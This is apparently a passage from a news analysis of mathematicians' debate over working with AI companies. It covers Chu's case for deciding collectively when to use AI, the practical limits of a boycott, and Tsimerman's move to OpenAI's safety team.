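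Chu wants mathematicians to decide collectively when to use AI, not to ban it from mathematics forever. If 60% of the mathematicians in a field wanted to use LLMs on a famous conjecture that had gone unsolved for 80 years, Chu would see nothing wrong with their going ahead together, much as astronomers pool money for a telescope. Deciding collectively would directly address the complaint about companies by taking away their control over which problems AI attempts. It would also protect students, though less directly, by leaving them problems that nobody had given to a model.

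The plan depends on the companies needing mathematicians. Chu says the companies need them to check proofs, write them up, join their staff and lend them prestige. The need for checking has shrunk since August. Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, and the proof would have been just as checkable if volunteers had refused to help. Companies still need people to explain their results, as the medallists also point out. But a company that mainly wants a headline gets it before anyone has understood the proof, so if mathematicians refuse to work through the proof, they may lose more than the company does.

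A boycott would also have to be nearly complete. If 99% of the roughly 8,000 research mathematicians at American universities refused to work with AI companies, 80 would still be available, and a company could make each of them a very good offer. Companies would find prestige harder to replace. OpenAI could easily find another mathematician for a promotional video, but few are as well known as Tao.

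People alarmed by AI disagree about whether to work for the companies developing it. Tsimerman announced on 23 July, just after receiving his Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity to draw others into AI safety. Chu also considers safety research critically important, but doubts that the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm, and urges mathematicians who enter the field to take an adversarial stance towards the companies.
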